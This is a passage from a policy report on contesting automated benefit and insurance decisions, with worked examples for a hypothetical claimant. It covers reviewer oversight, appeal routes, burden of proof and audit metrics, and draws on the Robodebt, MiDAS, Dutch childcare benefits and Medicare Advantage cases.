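The tool wrongly advises refusing 80 valid challenges. If reviewers have 10 minutes per case and simply follow the tool, they refuse all 80. If they have 90 minutes and still follow it in 70% of these cases, they refuse 56 and accept 24. The extra 3,467 hours then amount to about 144 hours for each valid challenge accepted, not counting any bad challenges the reviewers stop. If having reviewers judge each case before seeing the tool's advice reduced the 70% to 40%, they would accept 48 valid challenges in the same time, at about 72 hours each.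 The agency should therefore fund more review time and change the design together, because extra time alone takes many hours for each mistake corrected.

The agency could spend less time on easy files. If it allowed 30 minutes for each of the 774 challenges the tool supports, it would have about 115 minutes for each of the other 1,826 within the same 3,900 hours. But a reviewer who received a long slot would immediately know that the tool had advised refusal. It would be better to put all the files in one queue and let reviewers finish the easy ones early.

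A second reviewer adds considerably more work. Suppose the first reviewer correctly overrides the tool's advice to refuse for 24 people and follows it in all other cases. He refuses 1,802 challenges, 56 of them valid. Reexamining all 1,802 at 90 minutes each takes 2,703 hours.

| | Second reviewer sees the advice and the first refusal | Second reviewer starts from the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 56 mistakes he repeats | 70% | 40% |
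| People rescued | 17 | 34 |
| Hours per person rescued | 159 | 80 |

These figures are probably optimistic, because the mistakes the first reviewer misses will tend to be harder to catch. The second reviewer may also make new mistakes. If he wrongly accepted 2% of the 1,746 bad challenges, he would restore about 35 benefits by mistake, roughly as many as he correctly restored in the better version. The agency could send every disagreement to a third person, adding about 69 files a year. None of this would be worthwhile for a small late fee, but someone who has lost her only income has a strong claim to a second review.

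Daily targets can also leave reviewers less time than the staffing plan allows. If each challenge takes two hours, a reviewer can't finish four in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. If his manager expects 12, he has less than 40 minutes for each, whatever the written procedure requires. The EDPS suggests a maximum workload for each shift and no other duties during review. The ICO, in its *Human review* guidance, likewise asks for a manageable caseload.

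### Signs of nominal review

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that preserve the appearance of human control while weakening it in practice. Managers can look for signs of this in the agency's logs, but each sign can also have a harmless cause.

| Sign | Possible harmless cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Most reviews take a few minutes | The register's keeper has already corrected many entries | Whether reviewers opened the evidence that claimants sent |
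| Reviewers almost never disagree with the tool | The tool is nearly always right | The tool's measured error rate |
| Reviewers explain only their disagreements | The agency wants to learn from them | Whether a sample of agreements contains any reasoning besides the tool's |
| Refusal letters have the same wording | Many claimants raise the same point | Whether each letter answers that claimant's evidence |
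| Reviewers never telephone anyone or ask for documents | The files are complete | Whether they have the time and permission to do so |
| Staff often change inputs before running the tool | They are correcting real errors | Whether the changes match documents on file |

The disagreement rate is the easiest of these measures to misread. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) points out that a system with almost no overrides may be excellent, or its reviewers may rely on it too much. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. It holds that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing its decisions.

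Ms A.'s tool gives wrong advice in 134 of 2,600 challenges, so a perfect reviewer would disagree with it about 5% of the time. A reviewer who corrected its advice for 24 people and otherwise followed it would disagree less than 1% of the time. A 5% target would be useless, though, because a reviewer could meet it by reversing the advice in 134 files chosen at random, which would correct about seven of the tool's mistakes and add about 127 new ones. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends examining individual cases as well.

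Test files are a more direct check. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation supplies deliberately misleading information to see whether the reviewer disagrees with the AI. The agency could add invented claimants to the queue, each with good evidence and a wrong recommendation to refuse. If reviewers followed the tool in 28 of 40 such files, the estimated rate of following wrong advice would be 70%, although with so few files the true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 82%. The files have to look real, and reviewers should know the agency uses them, but not which ones they are. If managers used the results to punish individuals, reviewers might start rejecting the tool's advice to be safe.

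## Arranging who decides, who answers and where to appeal

Suppose the reviewer refuses Ms A.'s challenge after all, because the agency tells its staff to treat the register as correct until the register's keeper amends it. She needs someone who doesn't have to follow that instruction. Earlier choices by legislators and managers determine whether she can reach such a person, what that person may look at, and whether she has any income while she waits.

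*Designing for Contestation* proposes Australian administrative law as a model for software decisions, partly because Australia has refined it over about 40 years. When Centrelink, the government's benefits service, stops a payment, the claimant first goes to a review officer who took no part in the decision. She can then apply to a tribunal, in most cases twice, and after that to the courts. The Department of Social Services' *6.1.7 Steps in the social security review & appeals system* adds that a computer program's decision counts as a decision of the Secretary, the head of the department. Claimants can therefore challenge it in the same way as a decision made by a person.

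In October 2024 the Administrative Review Tribunal (ART) replaced the tribunal that Lyons and colleagues described, but the levels of review stayed much the same. Automation has tested this model since November 2025, when an algorithm called the Integrated Assessment Tool began setting the level of home-care funding for older Australians. The assessors who interview them can't change its result.

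### An internal reviewer or a separate unit

An internal reviewer already has the file and can correct a simple mistake with one phone call. But if the reviewer works for the manager who runs the fraud programme, each suspension they lift makes that manager's results look worse. About three full-time reviewers can handle the agency's 2,600 challenges, so putting them in a separate unit under a different director would add little cost. A lender with 40 challenges a year can't staff a unit, but it can send each file to a branch that had no part in the refusal.

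Governments sometimes replace appeals with internal review. In the UK, the Immigration Act 2014 replaced the right to appeal various immigration decisions to a tribunal with a review inside the Home Office. According to the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of administrative reviews*, the aim was a "less costly mechanism for resolving caseworking errors". Internal review may well cost less, but it would not help Ms A. if the reviewers had to follow the same presumption about the register.

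Internal review can delay an appeal. The Administrative Review Tribunal can't consider a Centrelink decision until a review officer has done so. Basic Rights Queensland, a community legal service, says its clients wait six months or more for that internal review. National Legal Aid's *NLA Submission to the Administrative Review Council Social Security Inquiry* proposes a 90-day limit. The Administrative Review Council was due to report by June 2026 but was still working out how to finalise its report in late July, according to its *Meeting of ARC 29 July 2026* (2026).

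A time limit needs a consequence. The simplest is to let the claimant go straight to the tribunal once the agency misses its deadline.

### Ombudsman, tribunal or court

An ombudsman investigates complaints about public bodies and can look for a fault that affects thousands of cases. In October 2026 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the health department had administered the aged-care assessment system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he recommended a law letting officials substitute their own decision when the algorithm's result is clinically inappropriate. The department only noted the recommendation. The investigation didn't test whether the clinical results were correct, so it changed nobody's funding.

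A tribunal can change an individual result through *merits review*, in which it uses the facts, the law and the policy to work out the right decision. AustLII's *Administrative Appeals Tribunal* explains that the predecessor of the Administrative Review Tribunal (ART) looked at each case afresh, without assuming that the original decision was correct. In *judicial review*, a court considers only whether the agency decided lawfully.

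In Ms A's case, a court might find that the agency acted unlawfully by ignoring her tenancy agreement, and order it to decide again. The agency could then read the agreement, explain why it prefers the register, and suspend her again. A tribunal with power to decide the merits could itself find that her former partner had moved out, which would settle the matter.

Limiting courts to reviewing lawfulness is easier to defend when the decision involves a choice that elected politicians should make, such as how much of a limited budget goes to home care. Court rulings also bind agencies in later cases. But where someone lived in a particular week is not a policy choice, so judges have no special reason to leave it to the agency.

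Merits review can be quick. In July 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal (ART) took a median of 10 weeks to finish Centrelink cases and changed the decision in 24% of them, according to its *ART Caseload Report* (2026). In disability insurance cases it took a median of 31 weeks and changed the decision in 70%. These figures cover one month and count settlements between the parties as well as rulings. The tribunal received 619 Centrelink applications that month and finished only 455, so the wait may grow.

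Social security appeals in the UK take about eight months, and claimants win 60% of those that reach a hearing, according to Benefits and Work's *Appeal waiting times rise to eight months as backlog builds* (2026). The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that open social security cases rose by 39% in a year.

A good tribunal doesn't make up for a poor internal review, because many people stop after one refusal. If the agency's reviewers wrongly refuse 40 people and a quarter of them appeal, the tribunal can help at most ten.

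### Who must prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) argues that this burden should fall on the operator of an AI system rather than on the person contesting its decision. The operator would have to show that the decision was fair and complied with the relevant norms.

The agency's own threshold of 0.60 supports this, because it implies that a wrongful suspension is one and a half times as bad as a missed fraud. Suppose 300 challenges a year remain in doubt after every reasonable enquiry, and half are valid. If claimants bear the burden, 150 people wrongly lose their benefit, which counts as 225 units of harm. If the agency bears it, 150 people wrongly keep theirs, which counts as 150 units. Putting the burden on claimants would do less harm only if fewer than 40% of the doubtful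 challenges were valid.

The agency should therefore have to prove both parts of its rule, that a partner lives with Ms A. and that she concealed it. A fraud score can't prove either. But it's fair to expect her to produce documents that only she can obtain, such as the tenancy agreement. If she refuses without a good reason, the tribunal can take that into account.

In Australian merits review, the tribunal works out the correct decision for itself. In *McDonald v Director-General of Social Security* (1984), the Federal Court held that neither side carries a formal burden of proof. This helps claimants without lawyers, because the tribunal can ask for missing evidence instead of ruling against whoever failed to bring it.

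### Whether the benefit continues meanwhile

Australian law allows "payment pending review", under which a claimant keeps receiving her benefit as if the agency had never stopped it. The Department of Social Services' *6.8 Payment pending review* tells officials to consider severe financial hardship, dependent children, medical conditions, the risk of eviction and whether the challenge has any merit. If the claimant loses, she doesn't have to repay the money.

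In the guide's example, which resembles Ms A.'s case, an official decides that Julia is living as a member of a couple and cuts her pension. She appeals, and the department may keep paying her the higher rate until the tribunal rules.

However, payment pending review is available only when the decision depended on a person's discretion or opinion, and the guide expressly excludes certain automatic suspensions. If software suspended Ms A. and nobody formed an opinion about her, she would probably not be paid, although Julia could be. Ms A. might argue that the law treats a program's decision as the Secretary's, but that does not obviously make it a person's opinion. The rule made more sense when automatic suspensions involved facts that nobody could dispute, but it now gives the least protection to people whose cases no official has looked at.

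At £100 a week, continuing to pay all 2,600 challengers during a four-week review would cost £1.04 million, including £720,000 for people the agency had rightly suspended. If the agency paid none of them during the review, the 800 people it had wrongly suspended would go without a total of £320,000.

A justification system can narrow this choice. The agency's tool supports 774 challenges, 720 of them valid. Resuming those payments at once would cost about £310,000 over four weeks, of which only £21,600 would go to people with invalid challenges. An official could consider everyone else on grounds of hardship. Ms A. needs this second route, because a tool that treats the register as correct would not support her challenge. Using software to decide provisional payments is also safer than using it to make final rulings, since a reviewer still examines each case within the month.

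### Deadlines and costs

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* describes a distinction that the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban draw between contestation rules and contestation standards. A rule sets in advance how people get notice, how long they have to complain and when they must get an answer. A standard gives them only the right to contest the decision and leaves the procedure to whoever runs it. Standards adapt more easily to different kinds of decision, but an agency that can choose its own timetable has little reason to hurry, and a person without income needs an answer by a fixed date.

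In Australia, most Centrelink decisions have no deadline for applying to the Administrative Review Tribunal, and there is no fee. But according to the tribunal's *We can review a range of decisions made by Services Australia*, a claimant who applies more than 13 weeks after getting the review officer's decision may not receive back payment. AustLII's *Social security appeals process* explains that a successful late appeal takes effect only from the date of the appeal, and that nobody has discretion to extend the 13-week period.

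If Ms A. lived there and waited 20 weeks after the review officer's letter, she could win and still lose at least £2,000. An agency needs some limit, because evidence disappears and it has to plan its budget. But it had no right to keep money it withheld by mistake. It would be fairer to accept a good reason for lateness, such as illness or a letter that went to an old address.

### What a successful challenge should bring

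The Australian tribunal can leave a decision as it is, vary it, replace it with its own, or send it back for a new one, according to the law firm Armstrong Legal. Replacement suits Ms A. best, because if the tribunal sends her case back and the agency runs the same software on the same register entry, she will get 0.71 again.

Something close to this has happened in Australia. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) complained that reviewers of automated assessments, including the tribunal, can only order another assessment, which the system then decides. A second assessment can still help if the first one contained a wrong answer, but if the fault is in the algorithm's rules, accurate answers will produce the same bad result each time. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports that reviews of the aged-care tool's results changed 132 and left 92 unchanged.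 Another 215 applicants withdrew, and 102 requests failed because the applicant had no *standing*, the legal right to bring the challenge.

The opposition's bill to restore assessors' power to override the tool passed the Senate in 2026, but the government moved to end debate on it, according to Aged Care Insite (2026). The government instead plans to allow reviews in exceptional circumstances from January 2027.

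Ms A. should have her benefit backdated to the day the agency stopped it. The agency should also remove the fraud marker from her file and tell any organisation it shared the marker with. Otherwise she could lose a second benefit because of the same false entry. If she paid bank charges because her rent payment bounced, she has a good claim to those too, though tribunals often can't help with them. The ART, for example, can't consider compensation for bad administration, which people have to claim through a separate scheme.

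Abiri argues that remedies should fix the rules an agency applies as well as the outcomes of individual cases. A tribunal that finds the presumption about the register unlawful should be able to tell the agency to stop using it, so that the next claimant doesn't have to win the same argument.

### A private alternative for platform users

Online platforms had weak appeal systems before the EU regulated them. *Designing for Contestation* describes a survey of 519 social media users by Sarah Myers West. Of these, 230 had appealed against the removal of their posts, and many reported that there were no instructions or that they got no reply. Another 245 had not appealed, some because they didn't know how and others because they expected no answer.

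Under the Digital Services Act, a user can complain to the platform and then take the dispute to an out-of-court body. National regulators certify these bodies, which must be independent of the platforms. The user chooses among them and can still go to court.

| | Australian benefits | Platforms under the Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Internal review | A review officer at the agency | The platform's own complaint staff |
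| Outside body | One public tribunal | Any suitable certified body the user picks |
| Effect of its decision | Binding, unless a party appeals | Not binding |
| Cost to the person | None | Nothing, or a nominal fee |
| Time | Median of 10 weeks in July 2026 | Up to 90 days, or 180 for highly complex disputes |

The European Commission counted more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok that these bodies reviewed in the first half of 2025. They overturned the platform's decision in about half of the cases they closed. The disputes are a tiny fraction of the millions of moderation decisions platforms make, and the figures don't show how often a platform restored the post after a reversal. One body, Appeals Centre Europe, finds for the user by default when a platform doesn't hand over the disputed content, so some reversals happen without a finding that the platform's decision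 was wrong.

The funding arrangements are better than the enforcement. If the user wins, the platform pays the appeal body's fees, and if she loses, she doesn't normally have to cover the platform's costs. Someone who earns very little from her account can therefore afford to appeal. However, a body that charges for each case and competes for users has a reason to rule in their favour, so regulators need to check its decisions as well as its paperwork.

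Non-binding review may be tolerable for a deleted holiday photograph. But if a benefits agency could ignore the tribunal, Ms A. could win her appeal and still receive no money. Losing an account that provides someone's income is closer to her case, so the outside decision should be binding there too.

### Who answers to Ms A.

Suppose the agency bought its justification system from a supplier. The fraud software relies on a register entry that nobody has confirmed. The justification system can't read handwriting, so it omits the landlord's letter from its summary. The agency has told reviewers to presume the register is correct, and the reviewer, who has 40 minutes, doesn't open the letter.

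Ms A. shouldn't have to work out which of these mistakes made her lose the benefit. The agency chose the software, bought the tool and employed the reviewer, so it should answer to her for the whole result and pay what it owes. It can then recover money from the supplier if the contract allows. The Australian rule that treats a program's decision as the Secretary's works this way.

She could hardly pursue the supplier herself, because she has no contract with it and may not know its name. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software but is little help in such cases, because it deals with injury, damaged property and lost data, not missed payments.

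Inside the agency, responsibility should go to whoever could have noticed each fault and put it right.

| Fault | Who could have found it | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| The fraud software used an unconfirmed entry | The team that tested the software | The official who approved its use |
| The tool left out the landlord's letter | The supplier, and the agency when it tested the tool | The supplier under its contract, and the official who accepted the tool |
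| Reviewers had to presume the register correct | Anyone who read the instruction | The official who issued it |
| The reviewer didn't open the letter | The reviewer | The reviewer if he had time, and otherwise the manager who set his workload |

It is important to name the official responsible for an automated system. Australia's aged-care law requires a public statement about automation, and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administration actions* (2025) records that senior executives arranged for software to make the funding classifications. An agency could go further and name one responsible post for each system.

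When two organisations share the work, some responsibilities can also fall to neither. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* investigated why Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hadn't updated its processes for cancelling job seekers' payments to reflect a change in the law. In the *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025), which responded to a second report, the department accepted the recommendations that concerned it and noted that it shared responsibility for some of them with Services Australia, which runs the payments. Sharing the work is unavoidable, but a claimant needs one body that is required to answer her.

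### When the reviewer gets the blame

The reviewer is the easiest person to blame, because his name is on the letter, even though he had little control over the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

In Australia, aged-care assessors enter an older person's answers and an algorithm assigns the funding. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the health department attributed inappropriate results to the assessors, even though it forbids them to correct those results. The independent MP Monique Ryan said the department had "missed the point". An assessor can fairly be held responsible for recording that someone walks unaided when she uses a frame, but not for the algorithm giving her too little help when the record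 is right.

Before an agency disciplines a reviewer, it should have to show from its logs that he could see the fault, had the authority to act on it, and had enough time. Ms A.'s reviewer could see the letter in the file, but the presumption prevented him from acting on it and his workload discouraged him from reading it. Most of the blame lies with the people who set those conditions. If he had been given two hours and no such instruction, the agency could reasonably hold him responsible.

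The same test protects claimants, because reviewers who fear blame will refuse doubtful cases.

### Who may change the rules the tool applies

A supplier should be able to fix a fault in its tool, such as a failure to read handwriting, subject to the agency's tests. It should not change what counts as evidence or how much weight evidence gets, even in a routine update. Only the agency should make those changes, with outside approval, and it should publish each one with its date and reasons.

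Parliament has to decide how much discretion software may use. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for officials who commission new Australian laws, says a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under legislation. Senate committees check whether software could apply fixed criteria where the law requires each case to be judged individually. But Parliament can still authorise a bad rule. UTS (2026), an Australian university, warned in June that a government bill on disability support would allow software to make even discretionary decisions.

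No broader framework exists yet. In September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill to require human override for high-risk decisions across the federal government. According to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (Kate Chaney MP, 2026), the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards.

### What the appeal body must see

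A tribunal can't correct a fault that the agency or its supplier conceals. *Designing for Contestation* cites the case of Houston teachers who lost their jobs partly because of scores from a private company's software. The company treated its source code and method as trade secrets, so the teachers couldn't check the scores. In 2017 a federal judge let their due process claim go ahead.

To avoid this, the agency should refuse to buy a tool unless the supplier agrees to disclose its workings to an appeal body, in confidence if necessary. For Ms A.'s appeal, the tribunal would need:

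- the decision record, with a working copy of the fraud software that scored her 0.71
- the justification system's version, its full output and the ranking it used
- every instruction to reviewers about evidence, including the presumption
- a log of which documents the reviewer opened, and the view he recorded before he saw the tool's advice

She should see the same material, except details about other people and any trade secret the tribunal decides to protect. If the agency can't produce something, the tribunal should not assume that the missing material would have supported the suspension.

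Published information about an algorithm should be detailed enough for outside experts to reproduce a result. The Australian health department released information about its aged-care algorithm in October 2026, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to do this. Reproducing a result is a good test for the tribunal as well. An expert should be able to enter Ms A.'s data and get 0.71, then remove the register entry and get 0.38.

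From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's privacy law must also explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in significant automated decisions, even when a person makes the final choice (HopgoodGanim Lawyers, *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*). Ms A. would learn from such a policy that software took part, but not what it did in her case.

### A route for Ms A.

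The route below combines the better features of these systems. It is a proposal, not current law in the UK or Australia. The ombudsman can act alongside the other stages, so Ms A. doesn't have to wait for him.

| Stage | Who decides | Deadline | What the tool may do | What she receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The agency | The day it suspends her | Fill in the facts and the rule | Reasons, the register entry, and how to object and get independent help |
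| Interim payment | A hardship officer | Five working days after she objects | Resume payment, but not refuse it | £100 a week until the review ends, with no debt if she was honest |
| Internal review | A reviewer in a separate unit | She objects within a month and the agency answers within a month | Arrange the evidence, and advise after he records a view | A reasoned letter and, if she wins, back payment and a corrected file |
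| Tribunal | An independent member, on the merits | She applies within 13 weeks, or later with good reason, and it rules within 13 weeks | Index and summarise documents that both sides can see | A new, binding decision, with interim payments until then if she needs them |
| Court | A judge, on questions of law | She applies within 28 days | Search the file | A ruling that also binds the agency in later cases |
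| Ombudsman | An investigator | At any time | Look for similar cases | A finding about the system, and recommendations to the agency |

If the agency hasn't answered her objection within the month, it keeps paying her and she can go directly to the tribunal. She would then need to persuade only one person who is allowed to decide that the register is wrong.

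## Checking that the route works and correcting the system

If a tribunal restores Ms A.'s benefit, the agency can close her file and go on suspending other people's benefits based on the same address register. To find out whether its review route works, the agency also has to look at people who didn't use it.

Suppose that in one year the agency's reviewers grant 744 valid challenges and 54 invalid ones. The agency wrongly suspended 10,000 people, so it has corrected only 7.4% of those suspensions. But its *overturn rate*, the share of decided challenges that end with the decision changed, is 31% (798 out of 2,600), which a manager could present as proof that the agency corrects its mistakes.

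### How each figure misleads

Another agency could have the same 2,600 challenges and 31% overturn rate, but have wrongly suspended only the 800 people with valid challenges. It would have corrected 93% of its mistakes. The overturn rate doesn't show the difference between these two agencies. The rate can also fall either because the software has stopped making obvious mistakes or because reviewers have become stricter.

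The filing rate, the share of suspended people who challenge a suspension, is 2.6%. A low rate might mean that people accept the decisions or that they never understood the letter. The share of wrongly suspended people who challenge is more useful. It is 8% here, but the agency can't calculate it until it knows how many suspensions were wrong.

A median time to decision doesn't show the longest waits. If the agency answered 1,400 challenges within a week and took four months to answer the other 1,200, its median would still be a week or less. The agency should therefore also publish the longest waits and the number of challenges still open. It should measure each wait from the day the payment stopped, because Ms A. is without money from that day, even if her letter arrives three weeks later.

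Reviewers agreed with the tool on 2,576 challenges, or 99%. The tool was right on 2,466 of these, but the reviewers repeated its mistakes on the other 110. To find such mistakes, someone has to reinvestigate a random sample of decided challenges without seeing the tool's answer or the reviewer's.

Comparing overturn rates between groups can hide discrimination. Suppose the register is slow to record separations, and 20,000 of the suspended people have recently separated.

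| | Recently separated | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Wrongly suspended | 4,000 (20%) | 6,000 (7.5%) |
| Valid challenges | 200 | 600 |
| Invalid challenges | 450 | 1,350 |
| Share of challenges that are valid | 31% | 31% |

If reviewers are equally accurate with both groups, the overturn rates will be identical, even though the agency wrongly suspends separated people at more than twice the rate of others. Separated people who are wrongly suspended are also half as likely as others who are wrongly suspended to challenge the decision.

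### Sampling the decisions nobody challenged

The agency can estimate how many errors went unchallenged by investigating 400 of the 97,400 unchallenged suspensions, chosen at random. On average, about 38 will prove wrong, an error rate of 9.4% with a margin of about three percentage points either way. This would mean that somewhere between 6,400 and 12,000 of the unchallenged suspensions were wrong. At two hours each, the investigations would take 800 hours, less than half a year's work for one full-time employee.

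The investigators need new evidence, because if they only compared each file with the address register, they would approve every suspension like Ms A.'s. They should also report how many people they couldn't reach, since someone who has lost her home or telephone may have been harmed more than most. A sample of 400 would include only about 80 recently separated people, so the margin of error for that group would be about nine percentage points. Drawing 200 people from each group and weighting the results by group size would give a clearer comparison.

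The United States already checks unemployment benefits in this way. Every week, states draw random samples of paid and denied claims, and independent state investigators audit them, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. For denied claims, the investigators read the file and conduct new interviews (O'Rourke, 2025, *Workers Denied*). Each year, they check at least 150 denials in each state for each of three broad reasons. In 2023, 11.26% of denials for one of these reasons, that the worker had not earned enough or worked enough hours to qualify, were improper, meaning that the worker was entitled to the benefit. This rate is based on a sample of 7,469 of an estimated 1.43 million such denials, and it implies about 161,000 improper denials nationwide.

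The programme separates mistakes in handling a claim from wrong results. In California, 97% of these denials contained an error but only 26% were improper. Nearly three-quarters of the errors were failures to follow the procedure for considering a worker's more recent wages, in cases where the worker didn't qualify anyway. In Georgia, 98% of errors came from incorrect wage records. A state could use these findings to decide whether to retrain its staff or fix its data.

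The investigators consider only the original reason for a denial, so they may not notice other problems with the claim. But they do examine the claims of people who never appealed. The programme also publishes an adjusted rate that leaves out errors the state corrected before the audit. Ms A.'s agency should do the same to see how much its review route contributes.

### Filing and overturn rates in Medicare Advantage

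Private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans often require *prior authorization*, meaning they must approve a treatment before paying for it. Some use AI to review requests, although the official figures don't separate denials by software from denials by staff. Patients appeal first to the insurer itself, so the figures below describe internal review.

In 2024 Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered. In June 2026 the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) published *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, which looks more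 closely at stays in skilled nursing facilities after hospital care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) compares those results with results for two more expensive kinds of care.

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Denials reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
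| Skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospitals | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Appeals over nursing facilities succeeded more than twice as often as appeals over rehabilitation, but the share of denials reversed differed by only about four percentage points.

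A 95% overturn rate strongly suggests something is wrong with the first decisions, but it doesn't mean 95% of denials were wrong. People with good cases may be more likely to appeal, and some appeals succeed because a doctor adds a missing document. KFF also points out that insurers may prefer to reverse their own denials. If an insurer upholds a denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and a reversal there lowers the plan's public quality rating.

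Random sampling gives a very different estimate of mistaken denials than appeal outcomes do. For HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, experts examined a random sample of 250 denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. They estimated that 13% of denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. More than 80% of appeals succeeded across 2019, so applying that rate to all denials would have greatly overestimated the number of mistakes. Counting only reversals would probably have underestimated it, since the Medicare Rights Center reports that insurers reversed just 3% of denials in the study.

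The newest figures cover 2025. A rule that applied for the first time required insurers to post them on their own websites by the end of March 2026. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) puts the overturn rate at 67%. The drop from 80.7% may not be real, because the 67% figure covers only non-urgent requests at six large insurers, and KFF weighted the insurers by enrolment rather than by number of appeals. Insurers may publish percentages without counts, so a rate of 0% could mean that every appeal failed or that nobody appealed.

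Differences between groups can also point to a fault. Insurers denied 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% from everyone else. Some of this gap might have a medical reason, and the inspector general recommended finding out.

Winning an appeal doesn't always stop an insurer from making the same decision again. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026) cites the board chair of a nursing home trade association, who said he had to help residents of his own facilities appeal up to 12 times to continue their stays, "winning every time". He has a financial interest in longer stays, but an insurer that loses to the same patient 12 times has evidently not changed how it makes these decisions.

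### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared people's benefit records with their tax returns and demanded repayment when the two seemed to conflict. Its software averaged a person's income over the whole period. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then honestly claimed benefits for the next six months with no income, the software would attribute A$1,000 of income to every fortnight of the year and calculate a debt. Between 2016 and 2020, more than 526,000 people received automated debt notices, according to Gilman.

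People who appealed soon began to win. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the minister Bill Shorten said that from 2016 the tribunal made a series of decisions questioning the legal basis for averaging. The royal commission into the scheme later found that the Department of Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. If the department disagreed with the tribunal, it could have asked a court for a final ruling.

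Each ruling bound the department only in that person's case, so the department could comply and keep averaging everyone else's income. It didn't appeal to the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran internal reviews admitted she had never read a 2017 ruling that the debts were not legally enforceable. When one woman's debt reached the Federal Court, the department recalculated it from her actual income rather than let the test case proceed, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022). The government wound the scheme back only in November 2019, and later promised refunds to more than 380,000 people.

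Part of the cause was poor organisation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes the royal commission's finding that the departments had no system for reviewing tribunal decisions or raising important ones with senior officers. There was also misconduct. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) found that two of the people referred to it over Robodebt had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and cleared four others of corruption. Figures reported internally therefore also need to go to somebody outside the department.

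The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the inquiry's recommendations, at least in principle. Yet in October 2024 the Department of Social Services announced that it would review another group of debts using its own interpretation of the law, even though a tribunal decision had cast doubt on its method two months earlier.

### Michigan's fraud accusations

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in 2013 and laid off nearly all its fraud investigators. MiDAS looked for discrepancies in up to six years of old claims. Like Robodebt, it averaged people's earnings, in this case over each quarter, so it could mistake honest reports of weeks without work for fraud. It then posted questions to the person's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. Many people no longer used their accounts, and the agency didn't write or telephone to alert them. If the person didn't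 reply, the software recorded a finding of fraud.

The agency accused more than 40,000 people of fraud in under two years and demanded up to four times the money they had received. People had 30 days to appeal, but most learned of the accusation after the deadline, so the number of appeals was a poor measure of the number of mistakes. A later review of more than 22,000 of the fraud findings concluded that 93% did not involve fraud.

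The few appeals that got through should still have been enough to alert the agency to the problem. Judges repeatedly criticised its evidence, which one said "would be laughable, were it not such a serious matter". Gilman cites reporting that the agency's managers complained to a senior official in the hearings system, who then put pressure on the judges. The agency stopped the automated findings in 2015, after the federal government intervened and claimants brought a class action. If it had telephoned 100 of the accused at random in the first month, it would probably have discovered the problem then.

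### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used software to flag childcare benefit claims as likely to be fraudulent. Low income and dual nationality counted against parents. The authority accused as many as 30,000 parents of fraud and told them to repay benefits, often thousands of euros. Parents couldn't find out why they were under suspicion or which documents were missing, and they waited a long time for answers to their objections.

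Appeals revealed less in the Dutch childcare benefits case than in Australia or Michigan, because the courts accepted the authority's harsh reading of the law. Until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest general administrative court, held that parents who couldn't account for part of their childcare costs had to repay the whole benefit. Reviewers and judges were applying the same unjust rule, so a low overturn rate would not have shown that decisions were fair, and counting failed appeals would not have exposed the rule. Checking how much money parents lost over a small missing payment would have exposed it.

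Officials also hid information about the system and misled parliament, according to Gilman. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. By then, more than 1,600 children of the affected parents had gone into foster care.

### Turning one success into a wider search

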